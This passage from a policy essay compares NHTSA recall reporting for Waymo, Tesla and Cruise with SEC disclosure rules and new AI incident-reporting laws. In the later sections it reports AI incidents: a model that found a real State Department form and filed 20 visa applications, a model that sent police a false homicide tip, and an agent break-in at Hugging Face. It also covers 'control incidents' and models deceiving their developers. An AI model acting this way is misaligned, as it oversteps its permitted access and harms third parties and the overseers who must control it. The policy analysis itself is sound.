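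In April 2024, NHTSA reported that it had reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 in which Autopilot's design could have played a part. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, and in 145 it left a slippery road. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved foreseeable misuse. NHTSA also doubted the recall remedy, since drivers had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse it. It opened a recall query and soon listed 20 crashes of cars that had already received the remedy.

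Investors learned from the risk factor that Autopilot crashes could lead to lawsuits. The recall report described what was wrong with the system, and only NHTSA's findings showed how many crashes there had been and of what kind. Tesla had supplied much of the crash data behind those findings, but under the materiality test it had little reason to include the data in its annual report. The fix went out over the internet at almost no cost, and Tesla's 2023 revenue was about $97 billion. A recall of two million cars for faulty steering columns would have been expensive enough to interest investors, but NHTSA would have required the same report.

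The table scores these documents on the five questions, as for Anthropic's prospectus. The last column isn't part of the score.

| Document | Which system? | What failure? | What conditions? | How often or how badly? | What safeguard? | Total | Does it explain why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo recall, school buses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes, though perhaps not fully |
| Waymo recall, flooded roads | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 4 | No |
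| Waymo recall, construction zones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Two possible reasons |
| Cruise recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Tesla recall, Autopilot | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 4 | Partly |
| Tesla's risk factor | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 2 | No |
| NHTSA's findings on Autopilot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

The five recall reports score 23 out of 25, nearly as high as Anthropic's technical accounts and more than twice as high as its prospectus. The scoring is somewhat generous, since a count of incidents earns full marks even without a rate. The construction zone report answers all five questions, yet readers still can't tell whether the cars failed to detect the roadworks or detected them and drove in.

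### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can drive on city streets but still needs human supervision in customers' cars. The investigation that has progressed furthest concerns poor visibility. It began in October 2024 with four crashes and is now an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras. These figures come from 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of reporting by Electrek.

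On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in that case. In one, NHTSA asked for emails, test records and data related to an internal document that Tesla had already submitted, whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras, so the document could show whether its engineers had expected trouble in glare or fog. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the warning for impaired cameras from red to yellow and removed its sound. Another question was whether 15 marketing statements had implied that FSD was more automated than it is. Tesla had until 12 August to answer.

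The public can't read the answers yet and may never see all of them. But people could learn from the questions alone that the document exists and that Tesla had made the warning less noticeable. They couldn't have learned either fact from the redacted crash reports.

NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations such as running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. It covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) by China's Xinhua news agency (新华社). In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. NHTSA doesn't seem to have announced a recall in either investigation.

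Investigators can also find evidence that software did not cause a crash. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that self-driving software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

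### Why recall reports get closer to the fault

The harm NHTSA investigates is physical and often public. School buses have cameras and crashes leave wreckage, so a company can't assume that it alone has evidence. NHTSA's evaluations of Waymo and the petition about Tesla's robotaxis all began with incidents that outsiders could see.

The legal standard also doesn't depend on the company's size. Waymo's vehicles illegally passed school buses at least a dozen times without hurting anyone, which could hardly matter to Alphabet's shareholders. Waymo still had to file a report because the standard is based on the risk to people on the road.

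The duty to repair is probably the main reason recall reports contain more technical detail than risk factors do. A carmaker can warn investors about a fault without understanding it, but to fix the fault, its engineers have to find out which versions have it and what to change. The Part 573 form requires information they need anyway. Engineers at NHTSA read the reports and can ask for more, while securities lawyers usually write risk factors for readers who can't check them.

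This pressure weakens when a company can avoid the fault without explaining it. Waymo kept its cars away from roads likely to flood, and took them off freeways to avoid closed lanes. These were sensible precautions, but they did not require Waymo to work out why the cars had not stopped. Waymo left the cause field blank in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, although it explained the school bus fault elsewhere in that report.

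The cause of a defect is harder to state when the behaviour was learned. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars that could roll through stop signs. Tesla had programmed this behaviour, so its report could list the exact conditions for it, including a speed below 5.6 mph, no pedestrians nearby and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road at the junction. Waymo did not program its cars to drive into roadworks. If a neural network misjudges a row of cones, the company may be able to identify the release in which the problem appeared and retrain the network on more examples without ever finding a cause it could state in the form. Such explanations usually go about as far as the school bus report, in which Waymo identified the change in prediction but didn't say why the new method misread a stationary bus.

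Even an accurate description of a remedy may not show that it works. "Improve the recognition of freeway construction zones" could mean that the error rate fell by 99% or by 10%. Companies don't have to include the tests that convinced them the fix works, and outsiders find out whether it does mainly from later incidents. NHTSA can ask for such evidence. In September 2026, on the day Tesla's Cybercab entered commercial service, the agency began examining the technical data behind the certification of the car, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

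Some failures are hard to define. In January a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day and the number of young pedestrians. The law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, but it doesn't specify how slowly a careful driver should pass a school.

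### What general-purpose AI lacks

A chatbot developer is in some ways better placed than a carmaker to file a report like Waymo's. It knows which version of a model gave an answer, often has a record of the conversation, and can update every user's model at once. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in contained much of what a Part 573 report would require, including a chronology and the safeguards the company had tested.

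But OpenAI published that account by choice. No federal law defines a safety defect in a general-purpose model or requires a developer to fix one, and no agency has an office like NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation for such models. A developer that finds its chatbot giving dangerous medical advice can change the training or add a filter without telling anyone.

Harm from a chatbot is also less visible than harm from a car. If a user follows bad advice at home, there may be no witness or wreckage, and the user may never connect the injury with the chatbot. Even when an incident comes to light, engineers may disagree about whether the model failed. A chatbot that answers a question about toxic chemicals may be helping a student, a safety inspector or a poisoner, so a company reporting such a failure would first have to say what the right answer was. Waymo didn't have to do this when its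 cars passed school buses, because traffic law already forbids passing a stopped one.

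## Proposals for more specific disclosure, and the objections

A developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it without a specific trigger, such as a data breach or harm to investors or consumers (Merken and Scarcella, 2026: *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Some reformers want companies to disclose more in the documents they write for investors and the public. Others want developers to report incidents to a government agency, much as carmakers report crashes to NHTSA.

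### The SEC committee's recommendation

The Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 2010 to advise the SEC, voted on 4 December 2025 to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" that makes companies hard to compare, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). PLI's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025) lists three requirements in the draft. Companies would have to:

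1. define what they mean by "artificial intelligence";
2. disclose how the board oversees AI, if it does;
3. report how they are deploying AI and, if material, its effects on their internal operations and on consumers.

The invented carmaker could meet all three with a passage like this:

> We define "AI" as software that learns from data. Our board's audit committee reviews our use of AI twice a year. We use AI in lane-keeping, a standard feature that has helped increase our sales.

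Investors would learn which product uses AI and who supervises it, but nothing about roadworks. According to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), the draft also proposed fitting the guidance into Items 101 (business), 103 (legal proceedings), 106 (cybersecurity) and 303 (management's discussion of results) of Regulation S-K. The list does not include Item 105, which covers risk factors.

Indemnify AI (2026), a vendor, told the SEC that the most useful addition would be management's best dollar estimate. That would partly show how bad a failure could be, but probably only for the company. In the earlier example of a rare failure that disrupts hospitals and banks, the company would bear only a small part of the loss.

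### Rules for AI developers, and a statement for everyone else

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want the SEC to consider targeted rules and guidance like those for cybersecurity, particularly for companies that develop high-impact AI. They also want companies to describe how they reduce the risks. They don't draft a rule, and much would depend on whether the SEC copied the cybersecurity rule's annual descriptions or its event reports. The annual descriptions have been padded and uninformative, while the event reports gave dates and identified the stolen data and disrupted services. An AI version of the event report could cover a chatbot's dangerous answers, which the definition of a cybersecurity incident leaves out. It would still apply only to material events at listed companies, so OpenAI, which isn't listed, would not have to file one.

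Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, explaining who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. This would reveal more about human oversight than a typical risk factor does. With Oxfam, he has also compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed and whether remedies exist.

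Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation could support such a document. It must report to shareholders at least every two years and include "objective factual information" on how well it has served its stated purpose. But the board chooses the standards, so it could count training courses for customers rather than errors that customers failed to catch. Most other AI developers are not public benefit corporations and would have to publish such a document voluntarily.

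### How the SEC responded

SEC chair Paul Atkins rejected the committee's proposal on the day of the vote. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that he argued existing rules already require companies to report AI's material effects. He said investors can rely on "our current principles-based rules", according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*. The SEC must respond publicly to the committee's recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) describes this recommendation as unlikely to produce a rule but useful to companies as a guide to good practice.

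The SEC is now trying to reduce what companies must disclose. In January 2026 Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K and asked for comments by 13 April. In February he called for "the minimum effective dose of regulation", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* (2026). In May the SEC proposed letting companies report earnings twice a year instead of quarterly, according to CHRO Association's *SEC’s Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026). Companies that switched would have fewer scheduled occasions to update their risk factors. The November proposal on executive pay is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication, and Morrison Foerster stresses that existing requirements remain in effect in the meantime. The SEC doesn't seem to have proposed anything on AI disclosure or Item 105.

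### Laws written for AI

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report certain AI incidents. California's law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The EU's AI Act has one reporting rule for the most capable general-purpose models, which the table covers, and a separate one for high-risk systems such as recruitment software.

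| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Largely the same as California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
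| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Similar to California's | Relevant information and possible fixes; the code adds the model, the chain of events, the harm and the root cause |
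| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | Annual reports by the new office | No report that the law requires |

California's SB 53 has narrow reporting triggers. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights only once it has led to death or injury, whereas the EU's code gives its signatories five days to report such a breach. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone, but only if the deception substantially increases the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

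OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of these laws. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research group GovAI, reports that California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The public can't judge how specific OpenAI's report to the EU was. California hasn't yet had to publish its first summary, and New York's duty has not begun.

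The next table compares the disclosures that the proposals and laws call for, not what companies would write. The second row covers a hypothetical SEC report on AI failures, copied from the agency's cybersecurity event report with an added question on safeguards.

| | Which system? | What failure? | What conditions? | How often or how badly? | What safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC committee's recommendation | Partly | No | No | Partly, for the company | Board oversight only |
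| AI version of the cybersecurity event report | Partly | Yes | Partly | Severity for the company | Yes |
| Public Risk Statement | No | Partly | No | Partly, for other people | Human oversight |
| SB 53 incident report | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| EU report under the voluntary code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Severity | Yes |

The EU report calls for the most detail, but it is confidential, so it would help officials more than customers choosing a model.

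### The White House Accord and the call for immediate notice

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on safety controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

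The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

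The government's call for incident reports followed an episode at Anthropic, which had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the filings in late September and told the government in October.

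The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the task force didn't specify any penalties or means of enforcement. The task force also didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting six days later, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The demand came in a press statement, which doesn't create a legal duty. One reason for companies to comply anyway is that the task force's leaders include Andrew Ferguson, whose FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic its demands for documents that same week.

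Three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The agencies ask developers to report near misses too, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

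This definition fits the visa applications and probably the Hugging Face break-in, neither of which involved the deaths or injuries that trigger most of California's law. It doesn't fit a chatbot that gives a customer instructions for a nerve agent, because the chatbot is doing what the customer asked. The task force's broader request, which includes jailbreaks, might cover that case.

Of these measures, only SB 53 and the EU AI Act bind developers now, and the RAISE Act will do so in January. The EU's code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require companies to report attempts by AI systems to evade human oversight, but it was still a proposal in September.

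### Whether materiality should stay the limit

Atkins's position has a principled basis, because a materiality standard keeps filings focused on what investors need and keeps the SEC out of disputes over safety policy, where it has little expertise. The SEC's climate disclosure rule shows how vulnerable a broader approach can be. The agency adopted the rule in March 2024, paused it within weeks because of lawsuits, and voted a year later to stop defending it in court.

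This objection doesn't defeat most of the proposals. The SEC committee kept the condition "if material" for disclosing AI's effects, and a rule modelled on cybersecurity reporting would keep the same test. Chakravorti puts harm to others in a separate document. The objection also doesn't apply to reports that go to a safety agency. NHTSA requires recalls for defects that hardly affect a carmaker's share price, and few people argue that recalls should depend on whether a defect matters to investors.

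### Attackers and rivals

Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, such as a flaw they haven't fixed. One solution is to give an agency the full report immediately and publish a shorter version after the repair.

California's anonymised summaries are a weaker compromise. So few companies train models large enough to fall under SB 53 that a summary must leave out a lot to keep them anonymous. The description "an agent broke into a platform where developers share models" would have identified the Hugging Face incident immediately. If officials removed all such clues, other developers could learn little from the summary.

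The concern about rivals is weaker when every competitor has to publish the same facts. A company may lose customers if it publishes its failure rate and its rivals don't, but a common rule removes that disadvantage. This argument doesn't justify requiring companies to publish their training methods.

### More boilerplate

Experience with cybersecurity guidance supports this objection. Companies wrote more in response, but their disclosures did not clearly become more informative. Requiring companies to describe board oversight of AI would probably have the same result.

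Regulators would have a better chance of getting specific disclosures if they asked questions that a general warning, such as "Our models may behave unexpectedly," would not answer. For example, they could ask how many control incidents a developer confirmed in the past year, which models were involved, and which safeguard stopped each one.

But numbers can mislead too. Suppose that developer A searches all its test records and confirms 20 incidents, while developer B searches a tenth of its records and confirms five. If B's other records are similar, it has had about 50 incidents, yet it looks safer than A. Companies would also have to report on the form how much they searched and how. Otherwise the form would penalise the more careful company, as NHTSA's crash counts penalise carmakers that detect more of their crashes.

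### Lawsuits and silence

Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps engineers, because it may show what failed and when the company knew. After Anthropic reported its own model's actions, the government task force publicly called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Another developer might take that as a reason to disclose less.

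GovAI recommends testing a safe harbour for early, candid reports. The task force apparently moved in that direction in mid-November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog, says the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. Such advice would not bind the agencies or protect a company from private lawsuits or state prosecutors.

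Aviation has a more developed model. US pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. Courts also can't admit NTSB accident reports as evidence in damages cases, although victims can still use the underlying facts. A similar approach for AI would protect a company's report but not its original logs, so it would encourage candour while still leaving injured people with evidence they could use.

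A safe harbour can't help with incidents that the company hasn't noticed. In July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Under a rule like California's, the reporting period would have started only in September, so the two months before detection wouldn't have counted toward the deadline.

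### Whether the government can compel the words

In 2012 the SEC required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products came from mines that financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to state, in filings and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court held in 2014, and again in 2015, that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment.

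A 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertisements gives the government more freedom to compel disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information. The court in the minerals case held that this lenient standard covered only advertising and labels at the point of sale. It also considered the required phrase a moral judgement that forced a company to "confess blood on its hands". The ruling left the duties to investigate and file reports largely intact.

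A 2024 Ninth Circuit decision concerned a requirement closer to AI risk reports. California had required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on a controversial subject. Companies had to give the assessments only to the state, and only on request, so keeping a report from the public doesn't necessarily avoid the First Amendment problem.

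A rule that required a developer to declare its model "a danger to humanity" would be vulnerable under both decisions. A rule that required the date of a break-in, the model's version and the number of systems it entered would be much easier to defend. A rule that required failure rates would be an intermediate case, because "The car left its lane in 6 of 400 runs" is a fact, but a developer could object that the choice of test implies a contested view of what counts as failure.

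### Changing the words or changing who checks them

Most of these proposals change what a company writes in its disclosures. A better form would not have exposed what Cruise left out of its crash reports. Officials discovered those omissions because they had other evidence.

The outside auditors in the White House Accord could provide this kind of check. An auditor could inspect the carmaker's test records and find, for example, that it had excluded the worst runs from its 400. But the December deadlines don't include publishing the results, so the auditor's findings might reach only the board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is fair because a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. After the Enron scandal, Congress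 created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies' accounts. The accord's published deadlines don't include anything similar.

Those financial audits don't cover risk factors either, since auditors read the risk factors only for conflicts with the accounts. The SEC could require an outside check on any test results a developer gives investors, but neither its advisory committee's three requirements nor the suggestions from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues include one.

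GovAI would go further than the accord and require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, along with checks that developers make the promised fixes. This proposal is the closest to the NTSB's role in the BlueCruise crashes. GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve, since investigators could learn little about an AI incident if the developer had deleted the logs.
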